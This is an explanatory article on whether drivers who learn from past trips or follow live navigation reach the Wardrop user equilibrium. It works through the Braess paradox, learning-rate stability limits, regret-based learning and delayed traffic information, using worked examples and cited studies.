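# Do drivers who learn from memory or follow live navigation reach the user optimum of a congested road network?

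## What does it mean for drivers to reach the user optimum?

Traffic assignment is the part of transport planning that predicts which roads drivers will use. To predict the effects of a new bridge or an extra freeway lane, a planner first estimates how many trips people will make, where they will go and by what means, and then assigns the car trips to routes. This last step is circular because drivers choose routes by travel time, and travel times depend on how many drivers choose each route. Planners usually resolve this by looking for a traffic pattern in which no driver has a reason to switch routes, given the travel times that the drivers' choices produce. This pattern is called the user optimum, user equilibrium or Wardrop equilibrium.

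Planners calculate the user optimum, but real drivers can reach it only by using what they know. Some know only the travel times of their own past trips, while others look at an app that shows many people the same live travel times. To say whether such drivers reach the user optimum, we first need to define "reaching" it, which can mean at least three things.

### Wardrop's principle

The standard definition comes from Wardrop (1952), *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, which considered two rules by which traffic might divide itself among several routes between the same two places. Under the first, now known as Wardrop's first principle, the "journey times on all the routes actually used are equal" and shorter than the time a single vehicle would need on any unused route. This is the user optimum. Under the second, the average journey time of all drivers, and therefore the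 total, is as short as possible. This is the system optimum.

Wardrop thought the equal-times rule quite likely in practice, because he expected traffic to "settle down into an equilibrium situation" in which no driver could save time by changing routes. He had no measurements to support this, and noted that nobody had yet studied a road network in enough detail. He also granted that the state of the roads and the comfort of the drive would affect drivers' choices.

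*Transportation Network Analysis*, a graduate textbook by Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), derives the principle by assuming that each driver wants the route with the least travel time and knows the travel times perfectly. If two routes are in use and one is faster, drivers on the slower route switch to it. The faster route fills up and the slower one empties until the times are equal. The times can differ if one route is so slow that nobody uses it. In one of the textbook's examples, 7,000 travellers choose between a road that takes 50 minutes even when empty and another that takes 39.2 minutes with all 7,000 on it. All of them take the faster road, and this too is a user optimum.

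Both assumptions are strong. Assuming that drivers always want the fastest route means they would switch to save even a second. It leaves no indifference band, a range of savings too small to bother about. Boyles and colleagues defend the assumption of perfect knowledge for commuters, who make the same trip every day and learn what to expect, but call it a poor assumption for places full of tourists.

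A closely related idea in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own choice. If each driver is a player who wants a short travel time, traffic is at a Nash equilibrium when nobody can save time by switching routes alone. With thousands of cars, this amounts to Wardrop's principle, because one car has no noticeable effect on a road's travel time. With few cars, the two can differ slightly, because cars come in whole numbers and it may be impossible to make travel times exactly equal. For the small examples below, it therefore makes sense to use the Nash condition and check whether any driver could have saved time by switching alone.

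### Two roads and eighteen drivers

The simplest nontrivial example has two roads. *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) reports laboratory experiments in which 18 people at a time repeatedly chose between a main road and a side road. A trip takes 6 + 2n minutes on the main road and 12 + 3n minutes on the side road, where n is the number of drivers on that road. Minutes here replace the experiments' own time units, which reduced the subjects' pay. The main road is quicker when empty and slows down less with each added car.

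| On main road | On side road | Main road time | Side road time | Total for all 18 | Could a driver gain by switching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 26 | 36 | 548 | Yes, side to main saves 8 |
| 11 | 7 | 28 | 33 | 539 | Yes, side to main saves 3 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 | 30 | 540 | No |
| 13 | 5 | 32 | 27 | 551 | Yes, main to side saves 2 |

With 12 drivers on the main road and 6 on the side road, every driver needs 30 minutes. A driver who switched to the side road would be its seventh car and need 33 minutes, while one who switched to the main road would be its thirteenth and need 32. No driver can save time by switching, so this split is the user optimum, and it is the only one.

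With a nineteenth driver, the roads can be at a Nash equilibrium even though their travel times differ. If 13 cars take the main road and 6 take the side road, the trips take 32 and 30 minutes. A main-road driver who switched would need 33 minutes on the side road, so no one has a reason to switch.

Moving one driver from the main road to the side road cuts the total from 540 minutes to 539, so twelve and six is not the system optimum. The driver who moves and the six already on the side road each lose 3 minutes, or 21 in all, while the 11 left on the main road each save 2, or 22 in all. Economists call a driver's effect on other people's travel times an externality, because he counts only his own minutes when he chooses a road. Selfish drivers would not stay at the system optimum of eleven and seven, since each of the seven on the side road needs 33 minutes and could have 30 by switching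 back.

The loss here is only one minute in 540, which hardly justifies a traffic policy. It is larger in other networks, but if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, as they do here, total travel time at the user optimum is never more than 4/3 of the total at the system optimum, whatever the shape of the network or the number of drivers. Boyles and colleagues prove this bound.

Authors define "system optimum" differently. Some minimise the longest travel time of any driver instead of the total. By that definition, 12 and 6 is the best split of the 18 drivers, because any other split leaves somebody with more than 30 minutes. From here on, the term means the split with the lowest total travel time.

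### A new road that makes every trip longer

The best-known example of a user optimum that is bad for everyone comes from the German mathematician Dietrich Braess, who published it in 1968 (English translation in Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005, *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*). Six cars travel from the same start to the same destination by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes 10n minutes with n cars on it, and a long road, which takes 50 + n minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The routes are equally good, so three cars take each, and every driver needs 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

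Now the city builds a connecting road, which takes 10 + n minutes, from the end of the first narrow road to the beginning of the other. A driver can use both narrow roads and skip the long ones. With traffic as it stands, that trip looks like 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 minutes, and somebody tries it. Boyles and colleagues follow what happens car by car:

1. The first driver to switch needs 81 minutes, not 70, because his own car adds to the traffic on the connecting road and on the narrow road he did not use before. He still saves 2 minutes. The three drivers with whom he now shares that narrow road go from 83 minutes to 93.
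2. One of those three switches as well and gets 92 minutes, a saving of one. Now two cars are on each of the three routes, and all six drivers need 92 minutes.

Drivers stop switching routes at this point. A driver who went back from the connecting road to one of the old routes would need 93 minutes, and a driver who left an old route for the connecting road would need 103. Everyone is on a fastest route, yet each trip takes 9 minutes longer than it did before the city built the road. Total travel time has risen from 498 minutes to 552, or about 11 per cent. In the system optimum nobody uses the new road, but no driver acting alone has a reason to stay off it.

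This effect, now called the Braess paradox, depends on the amount of traffic. Braess calculated travel times on the same network for 2 cars and for 20. With 2 cars, both take the new road and need 52 minutes, compared with 61 without it. With 20 cars, the narrow roads are so full that no driver wants to use both of them. Ten cars take each old route, all need 160 minutes, and the new road stays empty. The new road makes trips longer only at traffic levels between these two.

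In this network, the paradox is that drivers who find the user optimum end up with longer trips than drivers who fail to find it and keep to their old routes. Reaching the user optimum therefore means that no driver can shorten their trip by switching routes while the others keep theirs, but it doesn't guarantee that traffic flows well.

### The same traffic with different people in it

On the two roads, the user optimum fixes how many drivers take each road, but not which ones. Any 6 of the 18 can take the side road, so there are 18,564 possible assignments, all with the same flows and the same 30-minute trip for everyone. Selten and colleagues point out that this leaves drivers with a coordination problem. They may all understand the game perfectly and still not know which of them should take the side road today.

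In larger networks, the user optimum also leaves open how many drivers take each route. Boyles and colleagues give an example in which 60 cars drive from A through B to C, with two roads to choose from on each leg. At the user optimum, the two roads on the first leg carry 30 cars each, and those on the second leg carry 40 and 20. Suppose routes 1 and 2 begin on the same road, and routes 1 and 3 end on the road that carries 40 cars. The four routes could then carry 20, 10, 20 and 10 cars, or 30, 0, 10 and 20, or any weighted average of the two, and the road flows would be the same. As long as every road gets slower with each added car, there is exactly one set of road flows at the user optimum, but usually infinitely many sets of route flows produce it.

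A roadside sensor counts cars but does not record whether they are the same cars as yesterday, so counts that match the user optimum are very weak evidence of what any particular driver did.

### Drivers who choose by chance

So far each driver has kept to one route, which makes the user optimum a pure one. In a mixed user optimum, drivers choose among routes with fixed probabilities that make the expected travel time equal on every route in use.

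If each of the 18 drivers takes the main road with probability p, a driver on that road shares it with an average of 17p others and can expect a trip of 6 + 2(1 + 17p) minutes. A driver on the side road can expect 12 + 3(1 + 17(1 − p)) minutes. The two times are equal when p = 58/85, or about 0.68. On an average day, 12.28 drivers are then on the main road and 5.72 on the side road, very close to 12 and 6, and the expected trip takes 31.2 minutes.

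*Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) gives the corresponding figures for the Braess network with six drivers. Without the new road, each driver chooses between the two old routes with equal probability and expects a trip of 88.5 minutes. With it, each driver takes each of the two old routes with probability 5/13 and the new one with probability 3/13, and expects 93.7 minutes. The paradox remains, but the new road adds about 5 minutes to each driver's expected time instead of 9.

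In all three cases, drivers who choose by chance have longer trips than drivers who keep to one route, because random choices bunch cars together. With three cars fixed on each old Braess route, a driver shares the route with two others. If everyone tosses a coin instead, a driver can expect to share it with two and a half. Each extra car adds 11 minutes, so the expected trip rises from 83 minutes to 88.5. With thousands of drivers, half a car makes almost no difference, and the pure and mixed user optima practically coincide. In a laboratory with 18 people, or a simulation with a few hundred cars, the difference can be large enough to measure.

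### Three tests

A claim that drivers "reach the user optimum" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

The weakest test is the average test, which drivers pass if the mean number of cars on each road and the mean travel times over many days match the user optimum. A planner deciding about a bridge may only need this test. Boyles and colleagues mention that some modellers interpret the calculated flows as long-run averages.

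Drivers pass the settling test if the number of cars on each road stops changing from day to day, even if individual drivers still switch roads.

The fastest-route test holds on a given day if no individual driver could have saved time by switching routes while everyone else kept theirs. A driver's regret is the extra time he spent compared with the best route in hindsight. Someone who relies on a navigation app will care about this test more than the other two.

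Suppose that 13 of the same 18 drivers take the main road one day and 11 the next, alternating forever. On average, 12 drivers take the main road and 6 take the side road. The main road alternates between 32 and 28 minutes and the side road between 27 and 33, so each averages 30. The average over all the drivers' trips is 30.3 minutes. The average test gives a nearly perfect result. Yet traffic never settles, and some drivers have regrets every day. When 13 drivers are on the main road, each of them could have saved 2 minutes by switching alone, and when 11 are, each of the seven on the side road could have saved 3.

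If the swings are wider, with the number of drivers on the main road alternating between 15 and 9, the mean flows are still 12 and 6 and the mean time on each road is still 30 minutes. But drivers now average 32.5 minutes a trip, because each road carries more cars on its slow days than on its fast ones. A study would detect this loss by averaging travel times over drivers, but not by averaging over roads.

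Traffic can also settle away from the user optimum. If drivers won't switch roads to save 3 minutes, a split of 11 and 7 can last indefinitely, even though the seven on the side road have a faster route. The fastest-route test is the strictest of the three. On these two roads, only a split of 12 and 6 meets it, so drivers who meet it every day also meet the other two tests.

The mixed user optimum only partly meets these tests. No driver can shorten their expected trip, and the long-run averages match the theory, so in that sense the drivers have reached the user optimum. But the number of cars on the side road keeps varying, with a standard deviation of about 2, and the split is exactly 12 and 6 on only about one day in five. On the other days, some drivers would have been quicker on the other road. Selten and colleagues saw roughly the same pattern among their subjects, with averages near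 12 and 6 and numbers that kept varying. That pattern alone does not show whether people are choosing at random in the right proportions or still switching to the road that was faster the day before.

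## Do drivers who learn from past trips settle at the user optimum in theory?

The fact that no driver wants to leave the user optimum does not explain how drivers would reach it. Models of day-to-day learning assume that drivers remember how long past trips took, lean towards the route that seemed faster, and update their memory after each trip. In most of these models, traffic approaches the user optimum if drivers react mildly to differences in travel time, but may swing back and forth forever if they react strongly.

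### A weighted average of past trips

The standard model comes from Horowitz, who published it in 1984. As Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) write it out in *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics*, the same steps repeat every day:

1. Each driver has a remembered travel time for every route.
2. Drivers choose routes. The faster a route is in memory, the more drivers take it, although some choose a slower one by chance.
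3. The number of cars on each road determines that day's actual travel times.
4. Drivers update their memories. The new remembered time is (1 − η) times the old one plus η times today's.

The number η (eta), between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. If a driver remembers the main road as a 30-minute trip and it takes 36 minutes today, a learning rate of 0.1 changes the remembered time to 30.6 minutes and a learning rate of 0.5 changes it to 33. Older trips count less and less but never drop out completely. At a learning rate of 0.1, a trip made ten days ago counts about a third as much as today's. In this version, drivers learn the day's travel time on every route, including those they did not take.

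### How strongly drivers react

A simpler rule without memory or chance, applied to the 18 drivers on the main road and the side road, shows what can go wrong. With x drivers on the main road, that road takes (6 + 2x) − (12 + 3(18 − x)) = 5x − 60 minutes longer than the side road, so it is faster when x is below 12. Suppose that for every minute of difference, k drivers switch to the faster road the next day. The main road then has x − k(5x − 60) drivers, so the difference between its number of drivers and 12 is multiplied by 1 − 5k each day.

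The table starts with 15 drivers on the main road. Fractions of a driver make sense if each car stands for, say, a hundred.

| k | Distance from 12 each day | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 0.5 | 15 | 13.5 | 12.75 | 12.38 | Traffic approaches 12 steadily |
| 0.3 | × −0.5 | 15 | 10.5 | 12.75 | 11.63 | Traffic overshoots, but the swings shrink |
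| 0.4 | × −1 | 15 | 9 | 15 | 9 | The swings never end |
| 0.5 | × −1.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 18 | 3 | The swings grow until the road is full |

Traffic on the main road approaches 12 steadily if k is below 0.2 and reaches it in one day if k is 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.4, traffic swings above and below 12 by a shrinking amount, and above 0.4 the swings grow. At 0.4 the drivers pass the average test for flows but fail the other two. At 0.5 they fail even the average test, because once all 18 are on the main road, traffic there alternates between 18 and 3, which averages 10.5, not 12.

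The 5 in these formulas is the sum of the two roads' slopes, the 2 and 3 extra minutes that each added car causes. Traffic settles if k times this sum is less than 2, so on roads that slow down more sharply with each car, drivers must react more mildly for traffic to settle. Traffic overshoots when too many drivers switch at once, even though each is responding sensibly to yesterday's times.

### Why selfish moves lead to the user optimum one at a time

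If drivers switch one after another, no such limit applies. The proof uses a number called the potential, which falls whenever a driver saves time by switching. It works for all congestion games, in which each player chooses from shared resources, such as roads, and the value of each resource depends on how many players use it. Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and showed they always have a pure Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley later studied the wider class of games with a potential.

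In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) calculate the potential by adding up each road's travel times with one car, with two cars, and so on up to its current number of cars, then adding the totals for all roads. With 12 drivers on the main road and 6 on the side road, the main road contributes 8 + 10 + … + 30 = 228 and the side road 15 + 18 + … + 30 = 135, so the potential is 363. It is 366 for a split of 11 and 7, and 365 for 13 and 5.

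When the split is 11 and 7 and a driver moves from the side road to the main road, the side road's sum loses its last term, 33, which was his travel time. The main road's sum gains a new last term, 30, which is his new travel time. The potential falls by 3, the time he saves. In a larger network, each road he leaves loses a term in the same way, and each road he joins gains one. There are finitely many ways to assign drivers to routes, so the potential cannot keep falling, and drivers can stop only when none of them can save time by switching alone.

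The potential differs from total travel time, which is lowest at 11 and 7. In the Braess network with six drivers, the two switches onto the new road lower the potential by 2 and then by 1, but together raise total travel time by 54 minutes.

Dadi, Panageas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* that the argument requires drivers to take turns and know how busy every road is. Commuters rarely meet these conditions. If drivers move together, the potential can rise. With 10 drivers on the main road and 8 on the side road, a side-road driver who switches alone cuts the trip from 36 minutes to 28. If all eight switch, their trips take 42 minutes and the potential rises from 374 to 450. The potential falls if up to four switch and rises if five or more do. If k were 0.4, four would switch, since the roads differ by 10 minutes.

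Some models avoid overshooting by letting traffic adjust continuously. Friesz and colleagues (1994), in *Day-To-Day Dynamic Network Disequilibria and Idealized Traveler Information Systems*, showed that their adjustment process settles at the user optimum whether travellers have complete or incomplete information. But these models describe total flows, and Cominetti, Melo and Sorin (2010), in *A payoff-based learning procedure and its application to traffic games*, objected that nobody had derived them from the behaviour of individual drivers.

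### Drivers who know only their own travel times

Most commuters do not find out how long their trip would have taken on another route. Peque, Miyagi and Kurauchi (2018) note in *Effects of Traffic Information on Drivers' Day-to-Day Route Choices* that Horowitz had already proposed a version of his model for such drivers. Cominetti and colleagues analysed a similar rule mathematically. In their rule, each driver chooses a route at random, with higher probabilities for routes he remembers as faster. After the trip, he updates his memory of that route to a weighted average of the remembered time and the new one, and leaves his other memories unchanged. He never learns how many others were on the road.

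The weight drivers give their newest trip must shrink over time, for example to 1/n on day n. The weights must add up to infinity, so that drivers never stop learning, but their squares must add up to a finite number, so that chance variation averages out.

Under these rules, the travel times that drivers remember settle if their choices are random enough. Each driver's remembered time for a route then matches its expected travel time, given how the others choose. This resting point is a Nash equilibrium of a slightly altered game that rewards drivers for varying their routes, so it generally lies a little away from the user optimum. Because drivers still choose at random, the number of cars on each road keeps varying from day to day, as it does in the mixed user optimum.

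In the proof, "random enough" depends on each driver's sensitivity β, the amount by which each minute of remembered difference raises the logarithm of his odds of choosing the faster route. For each driver, the sum of the other drivers' β, multiplied by the largest delay that one extra car can cause, must be below 2. On the two roads, one car adds at most 3 minutes and each driver shares them with 17 others, so β must be below about 0.039. A driver at that limit takes a road he remembers as 10 minutes faster only about 60 per cent of the time. The condition becomes harder to meet with every driver added.

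Traffic may still settle when this condition is not met. For identical drivers, Cominetti and colleagues proved that there is still exactly one resting point if β times the largest delay is below 2, which here allows β up to 0.67. At that value, a driver takes a road he remembers as 3 minutes faster 88 per cent of the time. The averaged version of the learning process returns to this point when it starts nearby. In simulations it also returned from further away, but they could not prove that it always does.

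If drivers are more sensitive than this, there may be several resting points. Dumett and Cominetti (2018), in *On the stability of an adaptive learning dynamics in traffic games*, analysed the case of two drivers and two routes. It has one, two or three resting points, and from almost any start the averaged process approaches one of them. If the drivers are identical, they behave alike at one resting point. When they are too sensitive for that point to be stable, two others appear at which their habits differ. Two drivers who know nothing about each other can therefore end up with different usual routes, as a pure user optimum requires when the roads are similar.

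### Drivers who minimise regret

Real drivers probably do not all follow the same rule. *Routing Without Regret* (Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett, 2010) therefore assumes only that each driver's rule works well for that driver in the long run, as measured by average regret. Average regret is the driver's average travel time minus the average from taking the best single route every day. This is a more lenient standard than comparing each trip with that day's fastest route. Several simple learning rules bring average regret down to zero over time, whatever causes the congestion, and some need only the driver's own travel times.

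The two-road example shows why low regret limits the swings. When the main road alternates between 15 and 9 drivers, the average trip takes 32.5 minutes, but the travel time on each road averages only 30 minutes across days. A driver who stayed on one road would therefore save 2.5 minutes a day, ignoring the effect of their own car. This saving is the driver's regret. For two roads whose travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, it equals the sum of the slopes times the variance of the number of drivers on the main road, divided by the total number of drivers: 5 × 9 / 18 = 2.5. If everyone's regret falls to zero, the variance must also fall to zero, so the swings disappear.

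Blum and colleagues proved a version of this for any network with a very large number of drivers. As regret falls, it becomes rarer for more than a small share of drivers to be able to save more than a little time on a given day by switching routes. Drivers come close to passing the fastest-route test on most days. They cannot pass it every day, because a low-regret rule allows an occasional bad choice, and a driver who sees only his own times has to try other routes to learn about them. But no driver is often among the few who could save more than a little time. How long drivers take to get this close to the user optimum depends on how steeply travel times rise with traffic, and Blum and colleagues showed that no proof could remove this dependence.

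With a limited number of drivers, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a long-run pattern in which no driver would have done better by committing to one route in advance. Such a pattern need not be a Nash equilibrium. Dadi and colleagues designed a rule that achieves both low regret and an approximate Nash equilibrium for drivers who know only their own total travel times. Each driver gradually shifts probability towards faster routes but always keeps some on a set of routes chosen for exploration. The rule's worst-case bound on the number of days needed grows as the number of drivers to the power 13.5, which is about 10^17 for 18 drivers. Drivers may need far less time, but a bound this large gives commuters no useful guarantee.

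### When learning steps stay large

Most of these guarantees assume that drivers' learning slows down over time. If it doesn't, even multiplicative weights, a well-known low-regret rule, can fail to settle. A driver using this rule assigns a probability to each route. After each day, he multiplies each probability by a factor that is smaller for slower routes, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The strength of this reaction is called the step, and his average regret falls to zero only if the step shrinks over time.

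Palaiopanos and colleagues studied the smallest case, two drivers and two roads, with a large, constant step. If the roads are identical and both drivers start with the same probabilities, then from almost every start they end up alternating together between favouring one road and favouring the other. If the roads are unequal, traffic can be chaotic, with repeating cycles of every length and starting points from which it never settles into any cycle.

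A small change in the formula prevents this. If the factor falls linearly with travel time instead of exponentially, the expected potential falls every day until the drivers reach a resting point, in any congestion game. But the linear factor must stay above zero, which limits how strongly drivers can react. The exponential rule can also reach equilibrium with small steps. *Taming the Exponential Action Set* (2023) reports that earlier work had shown that multiplicative weights lead to pure equilibria, and Palaiopanos and colleagues add that this holds if the learning rate is small enough.

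*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analyses the exponential rule for a very large number of drivers on two roads. Traffic settles at the user optimum only if a number combining the drivers' step, the slopes of the roads and the amount of traffic is at most 2/(b(1 − b)), where b is the share of drivers on one road at the user optimum.

On the main road and the side road, b is 2/3 and the limit is 9. Traffic settles if each extra minute on a road lowers the factor for that road by less than about 9.5 per cent. If each extra minute lowers it by 11 per cent, the main road ends up with about 16.1 drivers one day and 7.9 the next. The average trip then takes 34.7 minutes instead of 30. Doubling the number of drivers roughly halves the largest reaction at which traffic still settles, so enough traffic makes the user optimum unstable however small the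 drivers' fixed step is.

On unequal roads, as traffic grows past the limit, longer cycles replace the two-day cycle, followed by chaos. On identical roads, the two-day cycle remains but becomes more extreme, until nearly everyone takes the same road one day and the other road the next. If travel times are proportional to traffic, total travel time then approaches twice its minimum.

Yet Chotibut and colleagues proved that in all these cases the long-run average number of drivers on each road exactly equals the user optimum, so the planner's calculated flows are correct on average even when traffic is chaotic. Average regret is proportional to the variance of the flows, so it stays above zero as long as the swings continue. The result therefore does not contradict that of Blum and colleagues, who assumed that regret vanishes.

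The model assumes that all drivers reconsider their route every day, know the travel times on both roads and react at once, which makes them more uniform than real drivers. Chotibut and colleagues extended the proofs to drivers of different kinds, so instability does not require identical drivers. But drivers who never reconsider their route reduce the number who switch each day, which has the same effect as lowering k.

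### Simulated drivers on larger networks

The proofs reveal little about what happens within a few weeks on a large network with traffic jams. Nagel (1996), in *Individual Adaption in a Path-Based Simulation of the Freeway Network of Northrhine-Westphalia*, simulated individual cars on the motorways of that western German state. At each point where a motorway crosses the state border, 2,000 cars waited to enter, each bound for another border point. Every driver had a list of the ten shortest routes. On the first day everyone took the shortest, and over the next nine days each driver tried the others. After that, drivers took the route they remembered as fastest, except that 5 per cent of the time they tested another one.

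By day 15, the pattern of jams hardly changed from one day to the next. Drivers had discovered the A43, a motorway that was not on any of the shortest long-distance routes, and the fast ways around congested areas had filled up. This is good evidence that the drivers settled, and the balanced congestion looks like a user optimum, but Nagel did not calculate the user optimum to check. Traffic did not oscillate more when he changed how drivers remembered past trips. He suspected that the randomness of the simulated driving smoothed out the swings.

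With learning, cars reached their destinations at a lower rate on day 15 than on day 1, when everyone took the shortest route. Nagel's explanation is that learning probably spread the congestion evenly over the network, whereas before some roads had been jammed and others rather empty. The trips were invented and the motorways had only one lane in each direction, so the result can't be applied to real traffic in the region. But it shows, on a realistic map, that drivers can settle into a pattern that is worse for them as a group.

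Peque and colleagues directly measured how far drivers were from the user optimum. They simulated 34,000 drivers for 100 days on a modified version of the Sioux Falls network, a common test case. They calculated the difference between the travel times of the routes drivers used and the time of the fastest route, which is zero at the user optimum. Some drivers learned only from their own trips. Others received the previous day's times for all routes, averaged over periods of 300, 500 or 5,000 seconds.

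Traffic approached the user optimum fastest with the 300-second average travel times. With the 5,000-second averages it did worse than with personal memory alone, because a driver learns little about the road at his own departure time from an average over 83 minutes. More information about other routes therefore helped only when it was accurate enough. The measure of closeness to the user optimum was approximate for the informed drivers, because it used the same averaged times.

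Traffic lights complicate the question because drivers' choices affect how the lights should be set, and the lights affect travel times. In *Unified Route Choice Framework and Empirical Study in Urban Traffic Control Environment*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2014) noted that researchers had studied the convergence of learning rules mainly in idealised settings. They tested several rules in a simulation of 32 intersections in Pittsburgh. The rules' relative performance depended on whether the lights followed a fixed plan or adapted to traffic, and every rule produced better overall traffic with adaptive lights. They judged the rules by network performance, so their results do not show how close the drivers came to the user optimum.

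### How fast commuters learn

Whether real drivers are on the stable side of these limits depends on how quickly they revise their memories. Wu and colleagues estimated this from vehicle tracks recorded in Ann Arbor, Michigan, during the evening rush hour from March to May 2022. They chose three pairs of start and destination, each connected by clearly different routes, such as a motorway and a road through downtown. They then estimated the learning rate and the sensitivity to time differences that best explained the commuters' choices.

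The estimated learning rate was 0.024, at which a commuter needs about 29 days of new travel times to replace half of an old memory. When Wu and colleagues let the rate differ between commuters, nearly all had rates below 0.1. The data did not rule out almost no learning. Wu and colleagues put a probability of just over 83 per cent on a rate above about 0.01, and at 0.01 half of an old memory would still remain after the study's 66 days.

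They also estimated a sensitivity of 0.39 per minute. The proof for drivers who see only their own times covers the 18-driver example only up to a tenth of that value. In the weighted-average model, a sensitivity of 0.39 would put the example's resting point at 11.7 drivers on the main road instead of 12. Near that point, one more minute of remembered difference moves about 1.6 drivers, which changes the actual difference by 8 minutes in the opposite direction. Each day therefore multiplies any deviation in the remembered difference by 1 − 9η, where η is the learning rate. At the estimated learning rate of 0.024, about a fifth of the deviation would disappear every day and traffic would settle without overshooting. Above a learning rate of 0.22, the swings would no longer die out. This includes the case where drivers remember only yesterday's times, which corresponds to a learning rate of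 1.

This calculation applies an estimate from a few commuters in one city to an invented pair of roads, and the estimate depends on the model. Wu and colleagues assumed that commuters learn the times on all routes every day, even on days when they do not drive, which they estimate is about six weekdays in ten. If people learn only when they travel, each trip probably has a weight above 0.024. The model also predicted artificial choices generated by a different learning rule fairly well, so a good fit does not prove that drivers learn by weighted averages. In data from a laboratory experiment, the model explained most of the variation when subjects had to rely on experience, but it fitted much worse when they learned about road conditions during the trip and could change their route.

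## What happens when many drivers react to the same live information?

Commuters who rely on memory change their opinion of a route slowly, which helps traffic to settle. Live information removes this stabilizing effect because a driver who follows the latest travel times behaves like someone with a learning rate of 1, and everyone who looks at the same app or roadside display sees the same numbers.

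Drivers can't learn about this morning's accident from memory. Live information can include it, but drivers who react to that information change the traffic it describes.

### Why live information is already old

A display can show the travel time of a whole trip only after some car has completed it. If the trip takes 30 minutes, the newest figure describes the trip of a driver who set off half an hour ago, but whoever reads it will be on the road for the next half hour. An app can give a more current estimate by measuring speeds on every stretch and adding up the travel times. But the driver still reaches the last stretch half an hour later, and by then other people have acted on the same figures. In *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021) treat both effects as a single delay between the state of the road and the moment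 when it matters to the driver.

Overreaction happens when so many drivers respond to the same information that the recommended route becomes the slow one. In the extreme case on the main road and the side road, all 18 drivers take the road with the shorter displayed time, and the display shows an empty road's travel time without traffic.

| Round | Main road on display | Side road on display | Everyone takes | Actual trip |
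|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | main road | 42 |
| 2 | 42 | 12 | side road | 66 |
| 3 | 6 | 66 | main road | 42 |
| 4 | 42 | 12 | side road | 66 |

The average trip takes 54 minutes instead of 30. Drivers miss the user optimum even on average, because the main road carries an average of 9 drivers instead of 12. A driver who always did the opposite of the others would need 15 minutes in one round and 8 in the next.

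The travel times on the display were accurate, but they were from the previous round. If the display updated after each driver chose, and each driver took the road that would be quicker with his own car on it, the first four would take the main road, the fifth would take the side road, and the 18 drivers would end up split 12 and 6.

Delay also makes traffic less stable when drivers react more mildly. Under the earlier rule, in which k drivers switch to the faster road for every minute of difference, traffic settled as long as k was below 0.4. That limit falls to 0.2 when the information is one round old, and to about 0.12 when it is two rounds old. At k = 0.3, the swings died out without delay. With information one round old, the number of drivers on the main road goes 15, 15, 10.5, 6, 8.25, 17.25, and the next step would put more drivers there than there are in total.

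### Simulated drivers with a travel-time display

Wahle, Bazzan and colleagues (2000), in *Decision dynamics in a traffic scenario*, studied delayed feedback by simulating individual cars on two equivalent routes. Drivers chose a route using travel times generated by the simulated traffic. A route's travel time was updated only when a car finished the route, so the information became more out of date as the route got busier. At the user optimum, the two routes would have equal and constant travel times. Instead, the times rose and fell, with one high while the other was low. The information destabilised traffic and made the system perform worse overall.

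Krall and colleagues worked out when such swings die out. In their model, cars enter two identical roads at a constant rate. The rate at which cars leave a road rises with the number on it up to a point, then falls as the road jams. Drivers get delayed information, so they are more likely to choose the road that was faster some time ago. If the delay is short, the swings caused by a small imbalance shrink until traffic is split equally, which is the user optimum in this model. Above a critical delay, the swings grow until one road is so full that cars enter it faster than they leave. Nearly all new drivers then choose the other road, and it jams too.

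The critical delay depends on traffic and on how strongly drivers react. If each road takes 10 minutes when empty and traffic is at 85 per cent of the two roads' combined capacity, the equations of Krall and colleagues give a critical delay of about 55 minutes with their chosen reaction strength, which is 0.1 per minute on such a road. The information in any working app is much newer than that. But at 0.39 per minute, the sensitivity that Wu and colleagues estimated for commuters, the critical delay is only about 9 minutes. At the milder reaction strength, if traffic is below about three quarters of capacity, a small imbalance dies out however old the information is. The danger is therefore greatest when roads are nearly full and drivers respond sharply, and it is hard to tell from theory alone whether the delay in a real city exceeds the critical delay.

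The same thing happened in simulations of individual cars on a five-by-five grid of streets, where longer delays led to growing swings between alternative routes and to jams at lower levels of traffic. Krall and colleagues tried two remedies there:

- They showed drivers an average over a long period instead of a single moment. This prevented jams when the delay was long, because brief peaks no longer moved everybody at once. With a short delay it caused jams, since an average over the past is itself old information.
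- They gave the information to only some of the drivers, while the rest picked one of the shortest routes at random. With nearly current information, every reduction in the informed share lowered the amount of traffic the grid could carry. With a longer delay, the grid carried the most traffic when only some drivers had the information. At the longest delay, it could even carry more with nobody informed than with everybody informed.

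### Which information leads to the user optimum?

In *Realizing Wardrop Equilibria with Real-Time Traffic Information*, Davis (2009) compared three ways of using live information to see whether drivers can reach the user optimum. In his simulation, a two-lane motorway leads to a destination 3 kilometres away, and a broken-down car blocks the right-hand lane after 2 kilometres. Drivers in that lane can turn off onto a slower bypass, which always takes about 120 seconds because it never fills up.

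At first, drivers compared the latest travel times, slightly smoothed, and took the faster route. Travel times on the motorway swung strongly, peaking about every 1,000 seconds, which is far longer than the information delay of roughly one trip. The swings were slow because the jam behind the broken-down car had to clear before drivers saw short travel times on the motorway again. Davis varied the distances and the amount of traffic, and the swings appeared whenever congestion pushed drivers onto the bypass.

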